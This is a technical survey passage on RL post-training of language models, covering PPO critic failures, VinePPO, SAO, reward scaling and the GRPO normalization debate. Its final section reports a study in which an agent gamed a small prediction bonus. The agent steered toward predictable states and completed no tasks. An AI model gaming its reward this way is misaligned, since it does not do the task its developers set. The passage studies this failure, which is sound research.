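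The two sides are partly measuring different things. Yue and colleagues are right that ordinary RL on familiar math often reduces the number of problems a model can solve given many attempts, but ProRL and the BoxNet result show that RL doesn't always have this effect. On problems that the base model almost never solves, RL can hardly lower the success rate, and it can make a very rare solution common enough to be useful. None of these experiments settles whether RL can create a solution that the base model would practically never produce.

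### Which fix addresses which problem

Several fixes for "primacy bias" pull a model in opposite directions, so developers need to know which early experience is causing the trouble.

| Fix | Early experience it addresses | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Random reset with a replay buffer | Data the agent collected early | Needs stored data that can restore the lost skills |
| Partial reset toward the initial model, as in LoRR | Early fine-tuning data | Strengthens the influence of pretraining |
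| Stronger KL penalty toward the initial model | Early fine-tuning data | Also holds back useful changes |
| Training mainly on hard problems | Preferences from pretraining | The model may forget easy problems |
| SELF | Preferences from pretraining | Still needs some correct answers to learn from |

The weight averaging that repaired overtrained SFT models is a form of partial reset, because it moves the model back toward its pretrained weights. ProRL instead replaces the reference model, which lets the policy move further from those weights. The replacement leaves the policy's own weights unchanged, so any overfitting to early RL data remains.

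## What goes wrong when a learned critic judges long answers

PPO uses a critic's predictions to work out which parts of an attempt helped, so errors in those predictions can distort the policy's updates. In robotics and Atari games, critics tend to overestimate reward. Critics for language models make different errors, and most of these get worse as answers get longer.

### Why value estimates run high in deep RL

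DQN, the Atari algorithm, learns Q(s, a), the reward expected after taking action a in state s. It trains each prediction toward

r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′)

where r is the reward just received, s′ is the next state and γ is the discount factor. The maximum causes trouble because the predictions contain errors. Suppose five actions are all worth exactly 0, and each prediction is off by random noise with a standard deviation of 1. Each prediction is right on average, but the largest of the five averages about 1.16.

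van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, found substantial overestimates in some Atari games. Each target contains the prediction for the next state, so the errors also build up. If the maximum adds 0.1 at every step and γ is 0.99, the predictions settle 9.9 too high. Their remedy uses one network to choose the action and another to score it. In the five-action example, a second network with independent noise would give the chosen action an average score of 0, which is correct.

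A robot has too many possible torques for an algorithm to compare them all. Many control algorithms instead train the policy to output actions that the critic rates highly, which has much the same effect as taking a maximum. *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods* (2018) showed that overestimation occurs there too, and introduced an algorithm called TD3. It trains two critics toward the lower of their predictions:

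r + γ min( Q₁(s′, a′), Q₂(s′, a′) )

Here a′ is the policy's next action with a little noise added. According to *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the noise gives nearby actions similar values, which makes it harder for the policy to exploit a narrow peak in a critic's predictions.

If the first critic picks the action it rates highest among the five worthless ones, the lower of the two predictions for that action averages about −0.10, which is a small underestimate instead of a large overestimate. *Parameter-free Reduction of the Estimation Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) notes that TD3 also underestimates values in practice.

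### Why PPO has no maximum to correct

PPO's critic predicts V(s), the average reward the policy earns when it continues from state s. Its training target depends on the tokens the policy sampled, rather than on whichever token has the highest prediction. With λ = 1, the target is the answer's final reward. These targets are correct on average, so noise in the critic doesn't push them upward. Taking the lower of two critics would only introduce an error, since the lower of two unbiased predictions with unit noise averages 0.56 below the true value.

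The policy learns to prefer tokens after which the critic's prediction rises, so it can exploit a mistake until new rewards correct the critic. *Backpropagating Verifier Rewards Through Continuous Flow Language Models* (2026) studies a different kind of language model, which learns by following the critic's gradient directly, as TD3's policy does. On an arithmetic puzzle, the policy exploited a frozen critic within a few hundred updates, even when the critic had received more pretraining. Refitting the critic after every policy update kept its predictions in a realistic range. Language models can therefore also fail this way, but ordinary PPO doesn't follow the critic's gradient, which is the step that causes the failure.

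### A critic that starts as a reward model

The first error that does occur in PPO comes from the critic's starting weights. In *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on competition math. An automatic checker supplied the reward, and the critic started as a copy of a reward model, as is common in RLHF. Accuracy fell as soon as training began, and the answers became much shorter. The checker ignored length, so the researchers looked for the cause in the advantages and found them too high for early tokens.

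A reward model tends to give unfinished answers low scores. When it serves as a critic, its predictions therefore rise as an answer grows, whether or not the reasoning improves. PPO computes a token's advantage by adding up the rises from that token onward, with each later rise weighted down by another factor of λ. If the prediction rises by 0.01 per token and λ is 0.95, a token far from the end gets a spurious advantage of 0.2. Tokens near the end get less because fewer rises follow them.

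Yuan and colleagues conclude that the model learns to favor early tokens and so writes less. They don't explain how favoring early tokens shortens answers, but one possible explanation involves the token that ends an answer. A wrong answer earned −1 in their setup. If the critic predicts −2 for an unfinished answer, stopping there with a wrong answer has an advantage of +1, so training would make the model more likely to stop early.

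A prediction of −2 is impossible if the critic can only output values between the lowest and highest reward. Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026), in *Best Practice Critic Optimization*, impose this limit with

V(s) = R_min + (R_max − R_min) · (1/2 + arctan(z)/π)

where z is the critic's raw output. They tested it on 1,460 math problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model could already solve, so a sound method should reach almost full reward. An ordinary critic made predictions outside the possible range of 0 to 1, and training became unstable. With the limit, reward climbed almost to 1.

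Yuan and colleagues' remedy is value pretraining. Before RL begins, they freeze the policy, sample answers from it, and train the critic on the final rewards. The critic's error dropped quickly at first as its predictions moved into the right range. It then fell slowly, which they interpret as the critic learning which tokens make success more likely. With a pretrained critic, answer length no longer collapsed. Of the three pretraining lengths compared after 100 steps of RL, 100 steps gave the highest accuracy on AIME, at 30.1%, compared with 20.6% for 50 steps and 25.1% for 150.

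### How a final reward fades on the way back

A second problem is the usual setting of λ = 0.95, which suits robots and Atari games better than language models, whose only reward usually comes at the end. *VAPO* (2025), a later paper from the same company, ByteDance, points out that 0.95¹⁰⁰ is about 0.006. This means only about 0.6% of the gap between the final reward and the critic's prediction reaches a token 100 places before the end, and reasoning models write thousands of tokens.

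This would do little harm if the critic were accurate, because its predictions would then carry the information to earlier tokens. But many implementations use the same λ to train the critic, with the target

V̂ₜ = V(sₜ) + Âₜ

where V(sₜ) is the current prediction and Âₜ is the estimated advantage. Suppose the critic predicts 0.5 everywhere and the answer earns a reward of 1. The target is 1 at the last token, 0.68 at 20 tokens before it and 0.503 at 100 tokens before it. The critic learns almost nothing about the early part of the answer, and the information needs many updates to travel back.

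Yuan and colleagues therefore set λ = 1 for the critic, which makes the final reward the target at every token, and keep λ = 0.95 for the policy to limit noise.

Developers can easily miss a badly trained critic. A common check is its explained variance:

EV = 1 − Var(target − prediction) / Var(target)

A critic's explained variance is 1 if its predictions are perfect and 0 if it always predicts the same number. When Qi and colleagues trained the critic with λ = 0.99, the targets consisted largely of its own earlier predictions. The critic could easily match these, so explained variance rose to nearly 1 even though training remained unstable. Training the critic on actual rewards made the policy learn faster and more steadily.

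The policy's λ can also depend on the length of the answer. *VAPO* sets it to

λ = 1 − 1/(αl)

where l is the number of tokens and α is a constant, 0.05 in its experiments. An answer of 10,000 tokens then has a λ of 0.998, and the final surprise keeps 82% of its weight 100 tokens back. At the first token, however, the weight is roughly e^(−1/α) for any long answer, which is only two billionths for this α. Later recipes depend less on the critic. Qi and colleagues recommend α = 0.4, which gives the first token a weight of about 8%. Hou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, use 1.5, which gives it 51%.

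### How much these repairs help

Yuan and colleagues compared PPO and GRPO on AIME with answers of up to about 8,000 tokens. Plain PPO scored 5.6% and GRPO scored 35.8%. PPO scored 29.4% with value pretraining alone and 41.9% with both value pretraining and separate lambdas.

In that last comparison, the run without separate lambdas has exactly the same scores on AIME and on a science benchmark as another run in which both lambdas were 1. If the settings were also the same, the 12.5-point gap measures the benefit of less noisy policy updates, not the effect of fading rewards in the critic's targets. In the RLHF experiments by Ahmadian and colleagues, λ = 1 worked best for the policy, but here 0.95 and 0.99 both beat 1 by about 12 points. A pretrained critic may be accurate enough that relying on it somewhat helps.

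*VAPO* combines these repairs with several other techniques and removes them one at a time. The scores are for a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on AIME 2024.

| Version | Score (%) |
|---|---|
| Complete recipe | 60 |
| Without value pretraining | 11 |
| Without separate lambdas | 33 |
| Without length-dependent λ | 45 |
| Without clip-higher | 46 |
| Without averaging the loss over tokens | 53 |
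| Without extra imitation of correct answers | 54 |
| With one answer per prompt instead of 16 | 55 |
| Plain PPO | 5 |
| DAPO, without a critic | 50 |

Three of the four largest drops came from removing one of the three repairs to the critic and its use. The drops add up to 123 points, but the full recipe gained only 55 over plain PPO, so the techniques depend on one another. Value pretraining seems essential when the critic starts as a reward model, but it may matter less elsewhere, since Qi and colleagues saw no benefit from warming up the critic in their small test.

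The ten-point lead over DAPO overstates the critic's contribution, because *VAPO* also trains the model to imitate its own correct answers, which DAPO does not. Without this step, the lead shrinks to four points. The result seems repeatable, since three runs of the complete recipe all peaked at 60 or 61.

### Critics that miss the decisive step

A critic can be right on average and still fail to show which step of a solution mattered. Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) tested this in *VinePPO* with a 7-billion-parameter math model. They closely estimated each partial solution's true chance of success by having the model finish it 256 times. They then sampled five possible next steps from the same point in a solution and checked whether the critic scored the best one highest. For most of training, it did little better than the 20% expected by chance.

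Yet the critics in their experiments had an explained variance of 0.7 to 0.9. Both results make sense if a critic mainly distinguishes easy problems from hard ones, which would account for most of the variation in rewards but give no guidance about steps within a solution. The critics' errors were also larger later in the solutions. Kazemnejad and colleagues suggest this is because early steps look more like the critic's training data, while later ones are more varied.

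Li, Yan and colleagues (2026) call this failure value flattening in *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model with PPO, then estimated the chance of success at 19 points along each of 64 answers, using at least 128 continuations per point. The chance of success often changed sharply from one point to the next, but the critic's predictions barely moved, and sometimes moved in the opposite direction.

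They trace part of the problem to the critic's loss. With λ = 1 and one reward R at the end, the target is R at all T tokens. Let vₜ be the prediction at token t and v̄ the average prediction over the answer. Each error can be split into two parts:

vₜ − R = (vₜ − v̄) + (v̄ − R)

Squaring both sides and averaging over tokens gives

(1/T) Σ (vₜ − R)² = (v̄ − R)² + (1/T) Σ (vₜ − v̄)²

The cross term disappears because deviations from an average add up to zero. The last term is the variance of the predictions within the answer, so the loss penalizes any change in the prediction. Suppose the true chance of success is 20% in the first half of a correct answer and 80% in the second. A critic that predicts these values has a loss of 0.25 + 0.09 = 0.34, while one that predicts 50% throughout has a loss of 0.25.

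Despite the penalty, exact predictions have a lower average loss than flat ones when the critic trains on many answers. Suppose every answer starts with a 50% chance of success, and halfway through the chance becomes either 90% or 10%, with both equally likely. Exact predictions then have an average loss of 0.17, compared with 0.25 for a constant 50%. With enough data and a flexible enough critic, the true probabilities always minimize the average loss, so the identity can explain flattening only when something limits what the critic learns. For example, a long partial answer almost never occurs twice, so the critic usually trains on only one outcome for it.

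Li and colleagues identify a second factor that fits this explanation. Neighboring states in an answer share nearly all their tokens, and the critic represents them in similar ways. Thousands of similar updates then push the predictions for the whole answer toward the same reward. The researchers found that the gradients from two tokens were less alike the further apart the tokens were.

Li and colleagues also reproduced flattening without a language model. In FrozenLake, an agent crosses a grid of ice to reach a goal and fails if it falls into a hole. Its moves have random results, and the reward is 1 at the goal and 0 otherwise, so the value of each square is the chance of reaching the goal from there. When they enlarged the grid and kept the training settings fixed, the critic's predictions became less accurate and smoother across the grid.

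The error is therefore not specific to text or Transformers. The test is weaker evidence about what causes the error, because a larger maze also gives the critic less experience of each square and can make success rarer. So ordinary undertraining could produce the same smooth predictions.

The harm from a flat critic depends on λ. At λ = 1, the advantage is R − V(sₜ). Li and colleagues point out that the critic's prediction then cannot bias the expected policy gradient, because it is made before the next token is chosen, though it can leave more noise in each batch. A completely flat critic would give every token in an answer the same advantage, much as GRPO does without a second model. At λ = 0.95, a flat critic does more harm because tokens far from the end would get an advantage of almost zero.

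### Training the critic at three positions

Li and colleagues' remedy, SP³O, trains the critic at only three positions, 30%, 60% and 90% of the way through each answer. Answers of at least 6,144 tokens get a fourth position at 95%. The critic still makes a prediction at every token, and the policy learns from all of them. The table shows average accuracy in percent on seven math benchmarks and six general reasoning benchmarks.

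| Model and benchmarks | PPO | GRPO | SP³O |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, math | 37.6 | 39.3 | 45.6 |
| Qwen3-4B, general | 52.0 | 56.4 | 59.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, math | 48.5 | 47.9 | 50.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, general | 64.4 | 64.9 | 66.4 |

SP³O improves on PPO by a large margin on the smaller model and by about two points on the larger one. On the smaller model, it reduced the critic's error in tracking changes within an answer by 36%, 11% and 21% at the three main positions. The critic was trained at these positions, so its error may have fallen less elsewhere.

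The choice of positions matters more than their number. With three random positions, the 4-billion-parameter model scored 36.6% on math, slightly below plain PPO. This is expected if every token was equally likely to be picked, because the critic's average loss would be about the same as when all tokens count. The result also weakens the variance-penalty explanation, since three random positions cut the number of penalized predictions as much as three fixed ones do. Fixed positions at 20%, 50% and 80% gave 44.7%, so the exact spacing seems less important than covering the whole answer.

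Training the critic at the extra position near the end of long answers raised the math score from 44.1% to 45.6% and cut a measure of repetitive text from 18.3% to 1.1%. Training it at 16 or 64 positions removed most of the benefit.

Hou and colleagues got a different result when they trained a model to solve math problems with Python. In one version, the critic learned only from the last token of each turn in the conversation. After 400 training steps, this version scored 87.3% on AIME 2025, compared with 89.8% when the critic learned from every token. But it also gave all tokens in a turn the same advantage, so the critic's training may not be what lowered the score.

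### Sampling continuations instead of training a critic

Kazemnejad and colleagues assign credit to individual steps without a learned critic. At each step of a solution, their method, VinePPO, has the model write nine continuations and uses their average reward as the value. A step's advantage is the change in this average from before the step to after it. The method works because a language model can restart from any partial answer when given the text so far, which most simulators don't allow.

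The estimates are unbiased but coarse. If the true chance of success is 50%, an estimate from nine samples is typically off by about 17 percentage points. Even so, 70–90% of the estimates were within five points of the true value, while the critic's share rose gradually to 65%. This is probably because many partial solutions almost always lead to success or almost always to failure, so a few samples are enough to estimate their chances accurately.

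Sampling made each training step take up to twice as long for a 7-billion-parameter model and up to five times as long for a 1.1-billion-parameter one. But VinePPO needed far fewer steps to match PPO's best accuracy, so it reached that accuracy in about two-thirds of PPO's time on the larger model and a third on the smaller. It also saved the 112 gigabytes of memory that a critic for the larger model would need.

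These savings may not hold for long answers. A solution with 20 steps needs about 180 continuations, and if each covers half the solution on average, the model writes the equivalent of 90 full solutions. An agent that works on a computer would also need a copy of its environment for every continuation. *ProAct* (2026) nevertheless applies Monte Carlo value estimates to multi-turn agents, adding them to GRPO and PPO.

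### Repair the critic or drop it

GRPO avoids all these errors because it has no critic, but it gives every token in an answer the same credit. *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a similar trade-off for agents, where critics are heavily biased when tasks are long and rewards are rare, and GRPO cannot separate critical actions from irrelevant ones.

Uniform credit is noisy but not wrong on average. A useless command will appear in both successful and failed attempts, so its positive and negative updates tend to cancel if there are enough attempts. The choice between repairing and dropping the critic therefore depends partly on how many attempts a developer can afford. Wei and colleagues express this with an approximate formula for how closely an update points in the ideal direction:

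similarity ≈ c / √(1 + ν/B)

Here B is the number of attempts per update, ν measures the noise, and c is the similarity that remains when there is no noise, which is 1 for an unbiased method. Suppose GRPO has c = 1 and ν = 4,000, while PPO has c = 0.8 and ν = 500. With 100 attempts per update, PPO has the higher similarity, 0.33 compared with 0.16 for GRPO. With 10,000 attempts, GRPO's is higher, at 0.85 compared with 0.78.

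Longer tasks favor the critic because they increase the noise. When Wei and colleagues lengthened a simulated running robot's episodes from 5 to 200 actions, GRPO's ν rose from 144 to 4,032. They measured these quantities only in control tasks, but their language models followed the same pattern. On computer-terminal tasks, PPO led GRPO by up to 5.9 points before GRPO caught up at 2,048 attempts per update.

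Compute use followed this pattern too. PPO with 128 attempts per update matched GRPO with 512, using an estimated 91 GPU-hours instead of 342. At 2,048 attempts, GRPO reached the same accuracy as PPO with 18–29% less compute. In the control tasks, PPO with λ = 1 performed nearly the same as the version that relied slightly on the critic's later predictions. Most of the benefit therefore came from using the critic as a baseline, which is also its safest use.

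Hou and colleagues give a practical reason to use critics again when training agents. Some attempts at a software task take far longer than others, and GRPO cannot compare a group until its slowest attempt has finished. By then, the policy may have changed several times. Their method, SAO, makes one attempt per task and trains on it immediately. It needs a critic because there is no group to compare the attempt with.

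SAO pretrains the critic on more data than usual and updates it twice for every policy update. It also freezes the critic's attention layers, which had caused large, unstable gradients. SAO skips tool output and links the last token of one agent action to the first token of the next, so the critic isn't judged on text the model didn't write.

On SWE-Bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 23.0% before training, 27.0% after GRPO and 29.8% after SAO. On AIME 2025 with Python, SAO scored 97.3% and GRPO 93.5%, and both used the same rule for discarding stale tokens. When Hou and colleagues replaced the critic with the average of the last eight rewards for each prompt, the score was 79.8%, slightly below the 80.4% before RL. They also report that SAO was part of the training of GLM-5.2, an open model with 750 billion parameters.

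Critics can also compete with group-based methods on single-turn math. Qi and colleagues' critic-based recipe samples one answer per prompt, while their group-based baseline samples 16 answers to each of fewer prompts. With the same total number of answers, the critic-based recipe did better on one 30-billion-parameter model and about equally well on another. This comparison leaves out the compute and memory the critic needs. Showing the critic the reference answer sped up learning on a set of 40,300 problems but led to earlier overfitting on a small set of 1,460.

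The evidence favors a repaired critic when attempts are long and resource-intensive, and GRPO when developers can generate large batches of short answers. Repairs still take careful tuning. In one experiment in *T1* (2026), which trains terminal agents with PPO, the critic's explained variance was −39, meaning that the variance of its errors was 40 times that of the rewards. Raising the critic's learning rate from 10 to 20 times the policy's increased explained variance to 0.11. *EasyPPO* (2026) reports that after changes meant to stabilize the critic, its predictions improved and rewards on coding tasks kept rising.

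Researchers also disagree about how finely a critic should divide an agent's work. *CAPO* (2026) argues that a mismatch in granularity has held critics back, and aligns policy updates with whole actions. *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) found that the critic's explained variance was higher when updates were aligned with turns, though it ran each method only once at each model size. Hou and colleagues, however, got better results with a separate advantage for each token.

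Some methods give credit to individual steps without a critic. *TRCA* (2026) describes one called GiGPO, which finds states that recur across attempts, such as a web page or folder the agent returns to, and compares what the agent did next. *Li²SAO* (2026) combines group comparisons with a critic.

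## Does the size of the reward still matter after normalization?

A critic has to learn how large rewards are as well as when they come, so multiplying every reward by a constant can change how well it trains. GRPO avoids this problem because it has no critic and divides the scale of the reward out of its advantages. But it computes the divisor from a handful of answers to one prompt, which makes training sensitive to how much those answers' rewards differ.

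### Reward scale in robots and Atari games

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2018) multiplied the rewards of simulated robots by different constants. They used DDPG, an algorithm that trains the policy to output actions the critic rates highly. Rescaling often had a large effect on learning. In one example, the agent learned nothing with multipliers below 0.01. The effects were inconsistent across tasks and multipliers, and they changed when the researchers added layer normalization, which suggests that the problem lay in how the networks train.

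If a critic predicts 0 for a state whose true value is 1, its error is 1. Multiplying all rewards by 100 makes both the error and the gradient of the squared error 100 times larger, so a learning rate that suited the original rewards is now far too high. An Adam-type optimizer cancels the factor in the gradient, but the critic's weights still have to change much more before it can output the new true value of 100.

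DQN avoided the problem on Atari by clipping every reward to between −1 and 1, which changes the task. In Ms. Pac-Man, a pellet is worth 10 points and a ghost at least 200, but after clipping both are worth 1. PopArt, which van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues (2016) introduced in *Learning values across many orders of magnitude*, rescales the critic's targets instead. The critic's prediction is

V(s) = σ (w · h(s) + b) + μ

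where h(s) is the output of the last hidden layer, w and b are the final layer's weights and bias, and μ and σ are running estimates of the targets' mean and standard deviation. The network only has to learn the part in brackets, which stays near the same size in every game. When the estimates change to μ′ and σ′, PopArt also changes the final layer:

w′ = (σ/σ′) w and b′ = (σb + μ − μ′)/σ′

This keeps every prediction unchanged. Without the correction, a rise in σ from 10 to 100 would multiply the bracketed part's contribution to every prediction by ten. Agents trained with PopArt instead of clipping learned to chase the ghosts.

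PopArt's μ and σ change slowly and apply to all states in a game, so a ghost is still worth more than a pellet, whereas GRPO uses a different divisor for every prompt.

### How reward scale sets the drift from the starting model

In RLHF, the scale of the reward matters even with a perfect optimizer, because the policy has to trade reward against the KL penalty. The best possible policy has the same form as each round's target in training with a moving reference, except that π_ref is now fixed:

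π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp(R(y, x)/β)

Matrenok, Menet and colleagues (2026) point out in *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* that the optimum depends only on the ratio of the reward R to the KL coefficient β, so multiplying all rewards by three has the same effect as dividing β by three.

The scale of the reward determines how far the model drifts from the reference model. Suppose the reference model gives a good answer 10% of the time and a bad one 90%, and the good answer's reward is higher by 1. With a KL penalty coefficient of β = 1, the best policy gives the good answer 23% of the time, and its KL divergence from the reference is 0.07. If the rewards are three times as large, it gives the good answer 69% of the time and the divergence is 1.0.

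A reward model's scale partly reflects how confident it is. Two reward models can rank all answers the same way, but the one with larger gaps between scores will move the policy further at the same KL coefficient β, so a developer who switches reward models may have to retune β. The scale of a checker's reward has the same effect. *Tulu 3* gives a reward of 10 for a correct answer, which is equivalent to a reward of 1 with a tenth of the KL coefficient.

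### What GRPO's division removes and what it adds

In the earlier example of eight answers scored 0 or 1, when two were correct, each correct answer had an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one had −0.58. If a correct answer earns 10 instead, the differences from the mean grow to 7.5 and −2.5, but the standard deviation also grows from 0.433 to 4.33, so the advantages are unchanged.

The advantages change if only one of the eight answers is correct. The mean is then 0.125 and the standard deviation 0.331, so the correct answer has an advantage of +2.65 and each wrong one −0.38. The reward for a correct answer is the same as before, but its advantage is larger because fewer answers in the group earned it.

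Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, work out what this does to the update as a whole. Let s̄₊ be the average gradient of log-probability over the correct answers and s̄₋ the average over the wrong ones. If k of G answers are correct, the average update from the prompt is exactly

σ (s̄₊ − s̄₋), with σ = √(k(G − k)) / G

Here σ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Without the division by σ, the update is σ² (s̄₊ − s̄₋). The last two columns of the table give these multipliers for G = 8.

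| Correct answers | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong | Multiplier with division | Multiplier without division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 | 0.43 | 0.19 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 | 0.33 | 0.11 |

A group split evenly between correct and incorrect answers has the largest multiplier with or without division by the standard deviation. The division only reduces the ratio of its multiplier to that of a group with one correct answer, from 2.3 to 1.5.

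Dividing by σ also changes the balance between the reward and the KL penalty, which GRPO adds as a separate term. Because only the reward's part of the update is divided, the effect is the same, apart from the step size, as leaving that part unchanged and multiplying β by σ. The closer together a group's scores are, the weaker the penalty is relative to the original reward. The effective KL coefficient is half of β for an evenly split group, about a third of β for a group with one correct answer in eight, and a hundredth of β when a reward model gives eight answers scores with a standard deviation of 0.01.

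### A bias or a better step size?

Dividing by the standard deviation has been controversial since *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) introduced Dr. GRPO, short for "GRPO Done Right", which leaves this step out. The paper argues that the division gives too much weight to questions that are very easy or very hard for the model. According to *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026), DeepSeek-V3.2 also leaves it out.

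With large groups, the objection has a precise form. If p is the model's chance of solving a problem, training without the division increases the average of p. Dividing by √(p(1 − p)) means that training instead increases the average of

2 arcsin √p

This function is steepest near success rates of 0% and 100%. Raising a problem's success rate from 0% to 10% increases its value by 0.64, while going from 45% to 55% adds only 0.20. Going from 90% to 100% also adds 0.64, although the model could already solve the problem.

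Bay and Yearick used 215,608 math problems with known success rates to calculate how much of the total gradient would come from problems that are almost always or almost never solved. The share was 13.9% without division by the standard deviation and 24.7% with it. In their simulation of 6,000 problems, GRPO, which includes the division, improved on the hardest problems, while Dr. GRPO, which omits it, stalled on them. The extra weight can therefore help on hard problems, but giving the same boost to nearly solved ones is harder to justify.

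Small groups limit the effect. A group with mixed results has at least one correct and one wrong answer, so with eight answers per group, the divisor can change the relative weight of two prompts by a factor of at most 1.5. With DeepSeek's original 64 answers, the factor can reach 4. A problem that the model solves 5% of the time will also produce eight wrong answers in about two-thirds of groups of eight, and the divisor makes no difference in those groups.

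*Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (Ge, Liang and colleagues, January 2026) argues that dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards adapts the step size to the local curvature, which is how quickly the gradient changes as the weights move. Steps should be smaller where curvature is high, because the gradient soon becomes out of date. In the paper's simplified model, the curvature for a prompt with success rate p is at most proportional to the variance of its rewards, p(1 − p). At a success rate of 1%, that limit is 4% of its value at 50%, so a larger step is safe. Dividing by √(p(1 − p)) scales up the step about five times as much at 1% as at 50%.

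They prove a better guarantee on convergence for GRPO than for training without the division if

(5/2) · (average standard deviation of rewards within a prompt) < 1

where the average runs over prompts and training steps. The condition held in their runs. But a better guarantee is not always faster training, and this proof assumes that each question has only one correct answer and that updates for different prompts do not interfere. In their experiments, gradients from different prompts were almost unrelated at first and became more entangled during training. They also measured a proxy for curvature, which had a correlation of 0.41 with the variance of rewards at the same checkpoint and almost none with the variance at other checkpoints.

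The experiments compared three versions that all subtract the group's mean reward. One then divides by the group's standard deviation, one divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch, and one does not divide. The table gives the final accuracy (%) of a 1.5-billion-parameter math model, averaged over three runs.

| Divisor | Grade-school math, easy | Grade-school math, hard | Competition math, level 2 |
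|---|---|---|---|
| Group's standard deviation | 97.2 | 87.1 | 58.3 |
| Batch's standard deviation | 96.1 | 85.3 | 55.7 |
| None | 95.1 | 84.2 | 54.1 |

The versions performed alike for the first 100 steps, when problems that gave any signal had similar success rates. The gap then grew to about seven points on the hard problems at step 300 before narrowing. Gains of two to four points are surprisingly large for a method that can reweight prompts by a factor of at most 1.5, but the ranking was the same on all three sets.

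The results for a 7-billion-parameter model differed between training sets. In a single run on harder problems, the version that divided by the group's standard deviation scored about two points higher than the batch version and six points higher than the version with no divisor. On a training set that the model could already mostly solve, the three versions scored 85.9%, 85.4% and 86.1%, differences that are within the variation between runs. Ge and colleagues scored slightly higher on that set, 87.1%, by choosing prompts more often when the model answered them correctly on some attempts and incorrectly on others.

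Both sides describe the same factor, 1/√(p(1 − p)). If every prompt had its own weights, the factor would change only how fast each success rate rose, and the curvature argument would settle the question. But prompts share weights, so progress on one can undo progress on another, and the factor also affects which prompts improve at the expense of others. This is the problem Dr. GRPO raises. For reliable right-or-wrong rewards and groups of eight, neither effect seems large.

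### Noisy scores and small differences

The dispute looks different when the reward comes from a learned model. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, describe such a reward as

r = f + e

where f is the answer's true quality and e is random error. If eight answers are equally good, f is the same for all of them and every difference in reward is an error. Dividing by the group's standard deviation stretches those errors to the same size as real differences in another group. Without the division, a group with tiny differences produces a tiny update.

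In the experiment, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model was trained on 10,000 real user prompts, and a reward model scored eight answers to each. The table compares GRPO with and without the division. The first two rows show win rates judged by GPT-4o, and the last shows the average number of distinct answers per prompt.

| Measure | With division | Without division |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval, adjusted for length | 48.7% | 52.6% |
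| Arena-Hard, creative writing | 61.1% | 68.1% |
| Distinct answers | 2.08 | 2.28 |

Removing the division also improved most measures when they added either of two diversity rewards. In their math experiments, where a program marked answers right or wrong, removing it made little difference. That result agrees with the results on the mostly solved training set, but it doesn't rule out the gains that Ge and colleagues saw with a smaller model.

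Even without noise, dividing by the group's standard deviation discards information about how far apart graded rewards are. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) compares a group with rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1 to one with rewards of 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55. After the division, both groups have advantages of −1.22, 0 and +1.22, although the gap in quality is ten times as large in the first. In a test run, a model trained without the division improved faster and reached a higher peak.

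With right-or-wrong rewards, the division changes only the length of a single prompt's expected update. *GradAlign* (2026) shows that with more than two reward levels, it can also change the direction. For example, if three equally likely answers have rewards of 0, 1 and 3 and are sampled two at a time, the ordinary policy gradient lowers the middle answer's score because its reward is below the average of 1.33. After normalization, the update depends only on which answer in each pair is better, not by how much. The middle answer is better than one alternative and worse than the other, so on average its score does not change.

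### A tiny bonus at full strength

Developers often add small rewards for things like correct formatting, assuming that a small coefficient limits their influence. Suppose eight answers are all wrong and one gets a bonus of 0.01. GRPO gives that answer an advantage of +2.65, the same as the only correct answer in a group of eight would get. A bonus of 0.001 would have the same effect. The advantage shrinks only when the bonus is about as small as the constant that keeps the division stable.

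Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, shows how badly this can end. The study trained Qwen3 models with up to 8 billion parameters to do household tasks in a text-based simulator. Success earned 10 points and failure 0. At each step, the agent also predicted what it would observe next, and a program checked the prediction against the actual observation. The bonus was

0.1 · (Φₜ − Φₜ₋₁)

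where Φₜ is the accuracy of the prediction at step t, between 0 and 1. Over a whole attempt, these bonuses nearly all cancel, and their total can never exceed 0.1.

In a group where every attempt fails, however, the bonus is one of the few things that differ between attempts. The software treated each step as a separate sample and normalized up to 200 of them together, which allows more extreme advantages than normalizing a group of four. Advantages in failed groups reached magnitudes of 5 to 9, compared with about 0.1 without the division. The agent drifted toward situations it could predict easily. It then succeeded less often, so more groups contained only failures. Eventually it predicted every observation correctly, used all 50 steps and completed no tasks.

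The table gives success rates for the 4-billion-parameter model, averaged over its last six evaluations.

| Prediction bonus | Treatment of rewards | Success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No | Division by the group's standard deviation | 49.5 |
| Yes | Division by the group's standard deviation | 1.0 |
| Yes | Same, but without groups where all attempts failed | 39.6 |
| Yes | Separate normalization of the bonus, with a cap | 31.2 |
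| Yes | No division | 51.6 |
| No | No division | 52.6 |

Removing the division from the start prevented the collapse, but reducing the coefficient from 0.1 to 0.03 or 0.01 did not. Once a policy had collapsed, neither removing the division nor fading out the bonus helped.

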